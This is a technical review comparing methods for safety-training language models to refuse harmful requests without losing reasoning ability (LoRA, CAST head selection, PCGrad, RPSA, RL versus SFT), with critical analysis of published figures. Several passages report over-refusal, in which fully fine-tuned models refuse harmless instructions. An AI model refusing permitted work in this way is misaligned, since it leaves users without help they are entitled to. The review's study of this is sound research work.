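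The ordinary rank of a matrix counts every independent direction, however weak, so it says little about an update from full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the stable rank, which gives weak directions less weight. If $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the singular values of the update (the strengths of its separate directions), then

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

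An update with one singular value of 10 and nine of 1 has rank 10 but a stable rank of 1.09. If all ten singular values were equal, the rank and stable rank would both be 10. Full fine-tuning produced updates with a stable rank of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers, while a rank-1 update always has a stable rank of 1.

The extra directions are not necessarily harmful, and some may come from the optimizer. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained the small language model GPT-2 from scratch on the same text with two optimizers. The final weight matrices had an average stable rank of 66 with AdamW and 115 with Muon, so a high stable rank partly reflects how the optimizer spreads out its changes. Rank-1 training can teach refusal, which is better evidence than stable rank that refusal needs few directions.

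### Results on distilled DeepSeek models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They tested reasoning on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and two sets of short programming problems, sampling 8 answers per question. Their safety tests included StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests.

The best LoRA checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model matched or beat the original model on reasoning. Their safety scores were about 0.03 lower than with full fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 14-billion-parameter model lost a little reasoning accuracy. Huang and colleagues found a much larger loss when they fully fine-tuned a larger distilled DeepSeek model on the same kind of data and its science score fell by 15 points.

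However, choosing the best checkpoint overstates a method's accuracy. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50%, and noise shifts each measurement by about 2 points. The highest measurement will average about 53%. Choosing from the same number of checkpoints for full fine-tuning makes the comparison between the two methods fairer, but the original model has only one checkpoint, so its score isn't inflated in this way. A model that "matched or beat the original" could therefore be slightly less accurate than it. Sampling 8 answers per question reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

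Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, show a way around this problem. For most of their benchmarks, they split the questions in two, used one half to choose the settings with the highest sum of gain on the new task and change in old abilities, and reported scores on the other half. They also tried a stricter rule, choosing the model with the largest gain among those that had lost no more than 2 points of old ability. In safety training, either rule would keep a developer from picking a checkpoint that reasons well only because it has barely learned to refuse.

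### Which rank, modules and layers matter

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then varied the rank of the LoRA updates and which parts of the model they changed. Rank 1 was enough for the best trade-off between safety and reasoning. They also applied LoRA to single weight matrices in the MLP, the block in each layer that transforms each token's representation separately. Changing only the up projection, which expands the representation, worked about as well as changing all three MLP matrices, and better on the two programming tests. Changing only the down projection, which then shrinks the representation, was noticeably worse.

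In the larger model, rank-1 updates to layers 17–32 gave nearly the same trade-off as rank-1 updates to all 48 layers. Updating layers 5–20 or 25–40, also blocks of 16, did worse.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) provides independent support for the importance of the MLP. The researchers copied selected weights from RealSafe-R1-7B into the distilled DeepSeek model it was made from, then tested the hybrids on harmful prompts that RealSafe-R1 refused and the original model answered. Of 30 prompts from each of three benchmarks, the hybrid with RealSafe-R1's MLP weights refused 19, 17 and 27, while the hybrid with its attention weights refused 5, 2 and 10. Copying the MLP weights also transferred over-refusal, with the MLP hybrid refusing 11 of 30 harmless prompts and the attention hybrid refusing none.

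The evidence about layers is less consistent. When Zong and colleagues added MLP weights four layers at a time, layers 8–11 came first in all six searches, which covered two pairs of models. In the 28-layer DeepSeek model, those layers are at about the same relative depth as layers 14–20 of a 48-layer model. Most of that range falls in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's early group, which did worse than their middle group. The two results may be compatible, because the layers where full fine-tuning stores refusal need not be the best layers for teaching it with LoRA. Adding more blocks also sometimes made the hybrids refuse less, so the layers do not contribute independently.

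### Why low rank might protect reasoning

Xue and Mirzasoleiman support their explanation with a simplified model in which each task is a linear map from inputs to outputs. The old task (reasoning) and the new task (refusal) depend on perpendicular sets of input directions, but examples of the new task also contain weak noise along the old task's directions. The correct outputs for the new task don't depend on that noise, so full fine-tuning eventually removes the model's response to those directions, which erases the old map. The loss on the old task rises to at least $C$, the loss of a model that always outputs zero.

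LoRA can change only $r$ directions. Under the model's assumptions, it uses them first for the new task, where the errors are larger, and erases parts of the old map only if it has directions left over. If the new task needs $r_{new}$ directions, the old loss after training satisfies

$$L_{old} \le C\,\frac{\max(0,\; r - r_{new})}{s_{old}} + o(1)$$

where $s_{old}$ is the stable rank of the old map and $o(1)$ is a term that vanishes as the noise becomes negligible. With one spare direction, the first term is less than 1% of $C$ when $s_{old}$ is 118.5, but 83% when it is 1.2. The rank also has to be high enough to learn the new task, whose loss is at least $C(1 - r/s_{new})$ whenever $r$ is below its stable rank, $s_{new}$. LoRA should therefore work best when the new task is simple and the old one is complex.

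Refusal plausibly fits the first condition. Researchers disagree about whether it depends on one direction in a model's activations or several, but both views imply far fewer than 40 to 100 directions. The claim that reasoning has a high stable rank is more of a guess, because we can't infer the rank of any weight matrix directly from the complexity of reasoning.

The explanation also depends on full fine-tuning running to convergence. In this model, gradient descent learns along each direction at a rate proportional to the input variance along it. If the noise is a tenth the size of the signal, gradient descent learns the new task about 100 times faster than it erases the old map. Stopping early would then also protect the old task, without any limit on rank.

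Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 chat model to refuse harmful requests and checked its performance on short language-understanding tasks. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and task performance. They suggest that following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning and therefore leaves fewer spare directions. But this model was also much smaller than the reasoning models, so its size may also explain the result.

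LoRA can work well on larger chat models. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained several on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same data, and with full fine-tuning on a mixture that added 12,000 general examples. All figures are percentages:

| Model and training | MATH-500 | MMLU | Successful jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) |
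|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B chat model | 71.2 | 70.4 | 40.1 |
| Full, safety data only | 60.4 | 67.2 | 0.1 |
| Full, mixed data | 61.4 | 68.8 | 16.3 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 70.2 | 69.5 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat model | 45.8 | 54.5 | 18.3 |
| Full, safety data only | 32.6 | 9.3 | 0.1 |
| Full, mixed data | 42.0 | 63.4 | 15.3 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 45.6 | 53.5 | 0.5 |

LoRA kept both models' mathematics scores within about 1 point of the originals while blocking most jailbreaks. Some of the damage that full fine-tuning caused and LoRA avoided was probably over-refusal. Fully fine-tuned Llama scored 9.3% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and Mou and colleagues found that fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless instructions.

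The results on rank do not match the theory, which predicts that extra rank should harm the old task and help with the new one. Instead, very small ranks tended to lower general performance more, and very large ranks weakened the safety gains.

Mou and colleagues instead attribute LoRA's advantage to the direction of its updates. In most layers, LoRA changed the weights more in total than full fine-tuning did. But the main input directions of its updates were nearly perpendicular to those of the original weights, with a maximum similarity usually below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

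The low similarity may come partly from how LoRA is initialized. Developers normally fill $A$ with small random numbers and set $B$ to zero, and the input directions of the update always come from $A$. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.016. A low similarity could therefore mean only that $A$ has not moved far from its random start. Low similarity might still protect reasoning, but it would not show that safety naturally occupies a separate part of the network.

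Measuring the models' internal activity gives more direct evidence. LoRA shifted this activity less than full fine-tuning did on harmless instructions and more on jailbreaks, which is what a developer would want regardless of the geometry of the weights.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tried removing a finished safety update's overlap with the original weights by deleting the parts that lay along the weights' 64 strongest input and output directions. Safety fell, and they had to scale up the rest of the update to compensate. The deleted parts evidently contained some of what the model had learned about refusal.

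### Low rank or a gentler learning rate?

LoRA's reputation for preserving old abilities comes largely from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). After instruction training on code, models averaged 50.9% on tests of earlier abilities with rank-64 LoRA and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. Rank seemed to control how much the models forgot, since the gap almost disappeared at rank 256 after similar training on mathematics, with scores of 56.7% for LoRA and 55.9% for full fine-tuning.

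*Optimizer-Model Consistency* disputes that reading. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B with a range of learning rates and compared checkpoints from throughout training. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided that fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining. Higher LoRA ranks generally gave a better trade-off than lower ones. They reproduced the earlier finding when they kept only the learning rate that was best for the new task, which suggests that LoRA had looked better because full fine-tuning used too high a rate.

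Joshi and colleagues found the same sensitivity without LoRA. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools and compared two settings. The one with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1 point lower on the new task but 9 points higher on a set of old abilities that included mathematics, code and refusing harmful requests. The size of the weight changes during training did not distinguish the runs with severe forgetting from the others, which fits Mou and colleagues' finding that LoRA did less damage with larger weight changes.

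Neither group trained models to refuse, and Joshi and colleagues leave open how LoRA would compare in their tests. But Zhang and colleagues' safety experiments also favoured a low learning rate, and ordinary SFT preserved most of their reasoning models' scores. To show that low rank itself protects reasoning, researchers would have to tune the learning rate equally carefully for LoRA and full fine-tuning, then compare reasoning scores at the same level of safety.

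LoRA does not always prevent the loss of reasoning ability. The *ThinkSafe* experiments used it throughout, yet the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model still lost 3 to 5 points of reasoning accuracy when trained on safety data from outside sources. Reasoning also declined in at least one other low-rank run.

### Preserved reasoning without safety

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* combined LoRA with DGR, in which the model rewrites the safety data in its own words. Xie and colleagues used QLoRA, a version that saves memory by storing the frozen weights at 4-bit precision. They trained updates of rank 16 for 15 epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The full fine-tuning runs lasted 5 epochs at five times that rate, so the table does not isolate the effect of rank. All figures are percentages:

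| s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal | Reasoning average | Safe responses | Harmful answers on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 57.8 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| Full fine-tuning, original data | 18.5 | 99.5 | 1.2 |
| QLoRA, original data | 58.0 | 38.3 | 56.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, rewritten data | 48.7 | 96.3 | 1.9 |
| QLoRA, rewritten data | 59.2 | 98.7 | 4.7 |

QLoRA on the original data caused no loss in reasoning, whereas full fine-tuning had lowered the score by 39 points. It avoided the loss only because it taught the model nothing about safety. Scores on all three benchmarks behind the safety average stayed exactly where they were before training, at 28.0%, 38.0% and 48.8%, and harmful answers on BeaverTails rose slightly.

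This run had oddly little effect. The original refusals were less familiar to the model than the rewritten ones, so they should have produced larger gradients. Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught refusal with LoRA and DirectRefusal, and in Xie and colleagues' tests, full fine-tuning on just 10 DirectRefusal examples was enough. Something may have gone wrong in training or testing this one model. Either way, it is a poor baseline for judging what rewriting adds under QLoRA.

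The run with rewritten data is more convincing because reasoning stayed at its original level while safe responses rose from 38.3% to 98.7%. A preserved reasoning score means little unless the safety gain from the same checkpoint is also reported.

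## Attention heads where safety and reasoning gradients conflict

If gradient conflict causes the safety tax, as Sun and colleagues' derivation implies, safety training should do the most damage in the parts of a network where the gradients conflict most. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this on attention heads, which are small components of each layer. They measured conflict in every head, trained different groups of heads on the same safety data and compared the losses. They call the method Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST).

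The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B v0.2. All three are instruction-tuned chat models, not reasoning models, though they can write out their steps when prompted.

### How CAST scores a head

Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which carries information between tokens, and the block contains several heads working in parallel. A head computes a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$ for each token. Its output at token $t$ is a weighted average of the values so far:

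$$\text{head}(t) = \sum_{j\le t} a_{tj}\,v_j, \qquad a_{tj} \propto \exp\left(\frac{\langle q_t, k_j\rangle}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. Queries and keys determine which earlier tokens a head draws on, and values determine what it takes from them. Cai and colleagues trained only the matrices that produce queries, so that they could attribute each change to a single head. Llama has 1,024 heads, and groups of four share their keys and values, but each head has its own queries.

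The conflict score has two parts. The first compares a head's gradient on 500 harmful prompts with its gradient on 500 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test:

$$O(h) = \frac{1 - \cos\big(g_{safe}(h),\, g_{MMLU}(h)\big)}{2}$$

This is 0 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 1 for exact opposites. The second part is sensitivity. Cai and colleagues removed each head in turn, measured how much MMLU accuracy and the refusal rate changed, and converted both changes to percentile ranks between 0 and 1. The score is then

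$$C(h) = O(h)\,\exp\big(R_{MMLU}(h) - R_{safe}(h)\big)$$

For example, a head with a cosine of −0.2 has $O$ = 0.6. If it ranks at 0.9 for MMLU and 0.3 for refusal, its score is 0.6 × 1.82, or about 1.09. Swapping the ranks lowers the score to 0.33.

A head can score highly even if its safety and reasoning gradients don't conflict. If they are perpendicular and its sensitivity is 2, it scores 1.0, more than a head with a cosine of −0.6 and a sensitivity of 1. The refusal rank also doesn't reflect whether removing a head makes the model refuse more or less. That could matter in reasoning models, because *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) traces some of their failures to refuse to attention heads that weaken refusal.

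The published averages do not fit the formula. Because the two ranks have the same average, the least sensitive quarter of heads should have a sensitivity well below 1, but in Llama and Qwen it averages 1.13. The averages for the four quarters (2.38, 1.86, 1.45 and 1.13) are almost exactly what the MMLU rank alone would give (2.41, 1.87, 1.46 and 1.14). The score may therefore not depend on how much each head matters for refusal.

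MMLU is also a poor measure of reasoning here, because the test prompt called for a single-letter answer. The main experiment therefore measures conflict between safety and multiple-choice knowledge.

### Losses from training every head

As a baseline, Cai and colleagues trained the queries of all heads with rank-32 LoRA. They used 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, half with harmful requests and half with harmless ones, for one epoch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The safety score is the average percentage of harmful prompts that the model resisted on three benchmarks, and all results are averages over three runs:

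| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 59.4 | 87.4 | 44.4 | 67.2 |
| Llama, all heads trained | 46.3 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 90.6 |
| Qwen, before | 68.6 | 91.0 | 67.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen, all heads trained | 67.8 | 24.2 | 26.8 | 88.7 |
| Mistral, before | 47.0 | 27.8 | 8.0 | 50.1 |
| Mistral, all heads trained | 38.5 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 73.0 |

Qwen lost less than 1 point on MMLU but 67 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The paper's sample outputs suggest why. The GSM8K prompt asked for a step-by-step solution, but the trained model often gave only a number. When asked for the total number of frogs in two lakes, one with 45 and the other with 20% fewer, it answered 66 with no working. The correct answer is 45 + 36 = 81. It also showed no working on a question about an internet bill, though its answer, 80, was correct. In a third sample, it refused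 to calculate a babysitter's pay for 50 minutes at $12 an hour.

Cai and colleagues call the missing steps "reasoning collapse", but the model may only have stopped writing its steps. That would explain why Qwen's MMLU score held up, since those questions don't require written steps. It would also explain why, after training, Qwen did slightly better on MATH than on GSM8K, although MATH is much harder. A general loss of mathematical ability should have hurt the harder test at least as much, whereas missing steps do the most damage on problems that chain several calculations together. The paper does not report how often the models skipped steps or refused, so the samples don't establish how much of the loss each failure caused. Starting the model's response with the first line of a worked solution would be an easy way to check whether it can still reason.

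Reasoning models may also learn to skip steps. *SAFEPATH* reports that existing safety training can reduce the depth of their reasoning on complex problems. It instead trains only an eight-token safety phrase at the start of the chain of thought. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-7B's GSM8K score from 81.0% to 26.6%, a drop similar to Qwen's. But s1.1-7B did even worse on MATH500, so skipped steps may not fully explain its decline.

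The losses are surprisingly large for LoRA, whose updates in Llama contain about 8 million parameters, or 0.1% as many as the model itself. But in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), rank-1 updates to MLP matrices reduced the reasoning ability of distilled DeepSeek models only slightly. MLP matrices may suit refusal better than query matrices do. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* finds many safety-critical weights in the value matrices and middle-layer MLPs of ordinary dense models, and CAST trained neither. The losses in CAST may also overstate the risk to a reasoning model, because Wang and colleagues found chat models more prone to forgetting than reasoning models when they trained both on safety reasoning.

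### High-conflict and low-conflict heads

Cai and colleagues then ranked the heads by conflict score, divided them into four equal groups and trained one group at a time. They kept the data and the number of steps the same, and also trained a random quarter of the heads for comparison. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in the middle and later-middle layers, roughly layers 10 to 25, but usually only a few in each layer. The table gives GSM8K accuracy:

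| Heads trained | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-conflict quarter | 68.8 | 36.2 | 19.0 |
| Second quarter | 69.3 | 30.0 | 18.2 |
| Third quarter | 74.3 | 29.9 | 19.6 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 77.2 | 83.8 | 18.8 |
| Random quarter | 75.7 | 71.4 | 19.4 |

In Llama, accuracy rose gradually as conflict in the trained heads fell, though training the lowest-conflict heads was only slightly better than training random ones. In Qwen, accuracy collapsed to about the same level for three of the four groups. In Mistral, the choice of heads made no real difference to GSM8K scores, but it did affect multiple-choice questions. Training the highest-conflict heads lowered the MMLU score to 27.8%, close to guessing, while training the lowest-conflict heads left it at 47.6%.

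Safety-tuning the lowest-conflict heads gave a higher average score on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and a common-sense test than tuning the highest-conflict heads, by 5 points in Llama, 18 in Qwen and 13 in Mistral. Safety scores were also 1 point higher in Llama and 4 points higher in Qwen, so weaker safety learning doesn't explain the gap in those two models. In Mistral, the safety score was 5 points lower.

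Cai and colleagues conclude that the loss of general ability comes mainly from a small group of high-conflict heads, but their further experiment on Llama casts doubt on this. When they trained every head except the lowest-conflict quarter, GSM8K accuracy was 73.2%. That run included all the high-conflict heads, so it should already have shown most of the damage. Yet training the remaining quarter as well reduced accuracy to 20.8%. They attribute the sudden drop to updating everything at once, but their conflict score does not predict it.

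### How well the score predicts the loss

To test the score's predictions, Cai and colleagues calculated how many points of general ability each group lost per point of safety gained:

$$\text{cost} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{general score before} - \text{general score after}}{\text{safety score after} - \text{safety score before}}\right)$$

For Llama's highest-conflict heads, the general average fell by 10.1 points and safety rose by 24.6, a cost of 0.41. For its lowest-conflict heads, the cost was 0.19. They then correlated the cost with the average conflict score of each group. They also re-ranked and retrained the heads using only gradient conflict or only sensitivity:

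| Outcome and score used | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost on all four tests: combined score | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Cost on all four tests: conflict only | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Cost on all four tests: sensitivity only | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Cost on MMLU: combined score | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Cost on MMLU: conflict only | −0.13 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Cost on MMLU: sensitivity only | 0.96 | −0.10 | 0.85 |

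Each correlation is calculated from four groups. With four points of unrelated, normally distributed data, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so one at least as strong as Qwen's 0.73 would appear by chance 27% of the time, and one at least as strong as 0.95 would appear 5% of the time. The combined score did correlate in the expected direction in all three models, which strengthens the evidence.

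Conflict alone predicted the loss on MMLU poorly, and in Llama the correlation was slightly negative. In Llama, however, conflict alone predicted the loss across all four tests as well as the score combining conflict and sensitivity did. In the other two models it did somewhat worse than the combined score. Four groups are too few to rank scores this close together.

When Cai and colleagues ranked Qwen's heads by gradient conflict alone, the third group had an average cosine of about +0.04, so on average its gradients did not conflict. Training that group still reduced GSM8K accuracy to 28.5%. Only training the group with the best-aligned gradients, with an average cosine of about +0.18, preserved most of the model's accuracy (83.7%). The third group's result suggests that conflict is not necessary for damage, at least when measured against MMLU, although Cai and colleagues describe it as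 necessary but not sufficient.

Measuring it against mathematics did not help. Cai and colleagues repeated the ranking with 100 GSM8K problems instead of MMLU questions, and also with only 100 MMLU questions. These are the GSM8K scores after training each group:

| Model and questions used for ranking | Highest conflict | Second | Third | Lowest conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 100 from MMLU | 66.0 | 71.6 | 73.8 | 81.0 |
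| Llama, 100 from GSM8K | 70.2 | 72.6 | 83.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen, 100 from MMLU | 86.8 | 58.8 | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| Qwen, 100 from GSM8K | 75.4 | 86.6 | 44.6 | 80.2 |

On GSM8K problems, Llama's lowest-conflict heads did the most damage. This is the paper's closest test of whether conflict with reasoning predicts a loss of reasoning, and the prediction failed. Cai and colleagues blame the sensitivity measure. Removing one head rarely breaks a chain of reasoning, because other heads compensate, so the score underestimates how much some heads matter.

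Using fewer MMLU questions barely changed the pattern in Llama, but the score for Qwen's highest-conflict group rose from 36.2% to 86.8%, the highest of the four. Qwen's results may depend on a nearly all-or-nothing behavior, whether the model writes out its steps. If so, an average such as the 71.4% for random heads could combine two runs with normal scores and one with a very low score. The paper reports only averages, not the separate scores that would show whether this happened.

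### What PCGrad changed

Cai and colleagues also trained the models with PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each gradient. They used the same 500 MMLU questions to compute the gradient for general ability.

| Heads trained | GSM8K, plain | GSM8K, PCGrad | Safety, plain | Safety, PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all | 20.8 | 71.0 | 90.6 | 89.8 |
| Llama, random quarter | 75.7 | 78.4 | 94.4 | 89.8 |
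| Llama, lowest-conflict quarter | 77.2 | 82.2 | 92.6 | 89.7 |
| Qwen, all | 24.2 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 77.0 |
| Qwen, random quarter | 71.4 | 36.2 | 78.6 | 74.6 |
| Qwen, highest-conflict quarter | 36.2 | 39.4 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| Qwen, lowest-conflict quarter | 83.8 | 84.4 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| Mistral, all | 11.6 | 29.7 | 73.0 | 58.9 |

The best evidence for PCGrad comes from Llama. Training all of Llama's heads with PCGrad recovered 50 points on GSM8K and lowered its safety score by less than 1 point. Qwen's GSM8K score returned almost to its original level, but its safety score fell by 12 points, and Mistral's fell by 14. Some of the recovery in those two models may reflect weaker safety training, which a lower learning rate or fewer steps could also produce.

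PCGrad did little for Qwen's highest-conflict heads, where it should have helped most. On randomly chosen heads, it halved Qwen's GSM8K score, although it slightly raised the other two models' scores. Leaving high-conflict heads out of training worked about as well as editing gradients. Training only the lowest-conflict heads, without PCGrad, gave Qwen 83.8% on GSM8K and 81.5% on safety, compared with 88.2% and 77.0% for PCGrad on all heads.

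PCGrad's gains may also come partly from the extra data. Standard PCGrad sums the edited gradients, so the model would have trained on the MMLU questions as well as the safety data. Mistral's scores suggest that it did, because training all heads with PCGrad raised its MMLU accuracy from 47.0%, before any safety training, to 53.1%. Removing a harmful component from the safety gradient would not normally improve MMLU by 6 points. A fair baseline would mix the same 500 questions into plain training. CAST did not include one, so it does not overturn the earlier finding that a well-tuned weighted sum usually matches gradient surgery.

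### Freezing the weights that reasoning uses

Another option is to ignore the direction of the safety gradient and protect whatever reasoning depends on. Chen, Li, He and Feng (2025) do this in *Reasoning-preserved safety alignment for large reasoning models*, or RPSA. As Xie and colleagues describe it, RPSA freezes the weights most critical to reasoning during safety training, and selects them using the diagonal of the Fisher information:

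$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r,\; y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi(y|x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

A weight has a high $F_i$ if small changes to it strongly affect the probabilities of the model's responses to reasoning problems. If we ignore interactions between weights, a small change $\Delta\theta$ moves the model's outputs on those problems by a KL divergence of about

$$\tfrac12 \sum_i F_i\,(\Delta\theta_i)^2$$

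Suppose two weights have Fisher values of 100 and 1, and safety training would change each by 0.1. The divergence is then about 0.505. Freezing the first weight reduces it to 0.005. Even if the second weight must then change twice as much for the model to learn the same refusals, the divergence is only 0.02.

Unlike gradient conflict, this measure remains useful when the average reasoning gradient is close to zero. The gradients from different responses then cancel, but their squares do not, so the Fisher information can still identify weights that reasoning relies on. Its weakness is the assumption about interactions, since changing many weights together could damage reasoning even if each looks unimportant alone. Testing an attention head by removing only that head can underestimate its importance for a similar reason. Xie and colleagues cite RPSA as a remedy for the safety tax but do not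 compare it with their own method.

Freezing these weights could weaken safety training if refusal also depends on them, but some evidence suggests that it mostly does not. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, a 2024 paper on individual neurons, found that the neurons important for safety overlap heavily with those important for helpfulness, but less with those important for reasoning. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) switched off neurons critical to reasoning and found that the models' internal activity still separated safe from unsafe content. The paper concludes that current safety training does not depend on deep reasoning. But a model can recognize a harmful request and still comply, so a better test of RPSA would measure refusals and reasoning scores as the share of frozen weights increases.

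## Reinforcement learning and supervised training on the same prompts

Most of the remedies so far keep supervised training and change either its data or the weights it can update. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) replaced it with RL. The paper compared two copies of each model trained on the harmful requests in STAR-1, one by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's responses and one by RL on the model's own responses. RL made the models safer and slightly better at reasoning, though SFT on STAR-1 had hardly hurt their reasoning.

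### How the RL training worked

PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, do without it. The simplest version of their algorithm, which Jia and colleagues adopted, works as follows:

1. The model writes a response to each prompt in a large batch, and a reward model scores it.
2. A KL penalty lowers the score if the response uses tokens that have become more likely since training began. For token $t$ of response $y$, the result is

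$$A_t = r(x,y) - \beta\sum_{i=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_{old}(y_i|x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{ref}(y_i|x,y_{<i})}$$

where $\pi_{old}$ is the model that wrote the batch and $\pi_{ref}$ the model before training.

3. Subtracting the average over the whole batch and dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantage.
4. The model trains on these advantages with PPO's clipping rule. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, moving it further in the same direction brings no benefit.

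GRPO, a widely used alternative to REINFORCE++, compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt. Suppose the average reward in a batch is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and every response to one difficult prompt earns 0.25. Under GRPO, all their advantages are zero. REINFORCE++ normalizes rewards across the whole batch, so their advantages are −1. Training then makes those responses less likely, but doesn't show the model what to write instead.

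The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing 8-billion-parameter model that scores general response quality. It scored the chain of thought together with the answer, so it may have rewarded clear, orderly thinking as well as safety. This is one way that training on harmful requests could help with mathematics.

### Scores after SFT and RL

Jia and colleagues measured safety with AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions scored from 0 to 1, and AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests across 314 kinds of risk. They also ran SFT on SafeChain and on R2D-R1, another set of safety examples with long chains of thought. Reasoning scores are percentages:

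| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled 7B, before | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 92.0 | 46.3 | 30.5 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 46.5 | 86.8 | 39.6 | 29.4 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5 | 91.1 | 42.6 | 28.6 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 91.8 | 46.9 | 31.9 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 92.3 | 49.5 | 32.1 |
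| Qwen3-8B, before | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 96.4 | 74.2 | 40.6 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 51.8 | 91.7 | 60.1 | 36.0 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0 | 95.0 | 67.6 | 39.1 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 95.5 | 74.7 | 42.6 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 96.4 | 75.2 | 44.1 |

The DeepSeek model averaged 54.5% on the four reasoning tests before training, 54.5% after SFT on STAR-1 and 55.9% after RL. SFT on R2D-R1 lowered the average to 50.6%. Switching SFT datasets therefore changed the average by 3.9 points, and switching from SFT on STAR-1 to RL changed it by 1.4. For Qwen3-8B, the differences were 8.2 and 0.4 points.

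These gaps between datasets partly reflect the amount of training. STAR-1's 1,000 examples, repeated five times in batches of 256, give about 20 weight updates, while one pass through SafeChain's 40,000 examples gives about 156. The learning rate was also low, at 5 × 10⁻⁶, the value Zhang and colleagues had found best. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning at low learning rates tends to preserve a model's existing features and abilities, which fits the small loss of reasoning ability after SFT here.

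RL's gain on AIME24 is probably more than sampling noise. The published percentages are consistent with 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems, which would make the standard error of a difference between two models at most about 1.6 points. The RL model beat the original DeepSeek model by 3.2 points. But each result apparently comes from a single training run, and on AIME25 the RL model scored only 0.3 points higher than the SFT model trained on STAR-1. The safety gain is also uncertain, because neither safety test includes harmless requests, which would help show whether some of the gain is over-refusal.

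RL may have a clearer advantage when the safety data comes from an unrelated model. On IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny, SFT on STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score by 0.02, while RL raised it by more than 0.05. Jia and colleagues found that Granite predicted STAR-1's text less well than the DeepSeek model did, which had learned to reason from the source of that text. Granite also started out safer, so it had less room to improve.

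### Does entropy explain the difference?

Jia and colleagues attribute RL's better reasoning scores to entropy, which measures how undecided a model is about its next token:

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j}\log_2 p_{t,j}$$

Researchers ran the original DeepSeek model and its SFT and RL versions over the same chains of thought, all written by the original model. They measured the entropy of each model's next-token predictions at "wait", "hmm", "but" and "alternatively", words where a model often reconsiders its approach. Entropy is 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely and 3 bits when eight are.

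| Version | Entropy on AttaQ | Entropy on AIME24 | AIME24 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.24 | 3.12 | 46.3 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.12 | 2.73 | 46.9 |
| RL | 0.09 | 3.00 | 49.5 |

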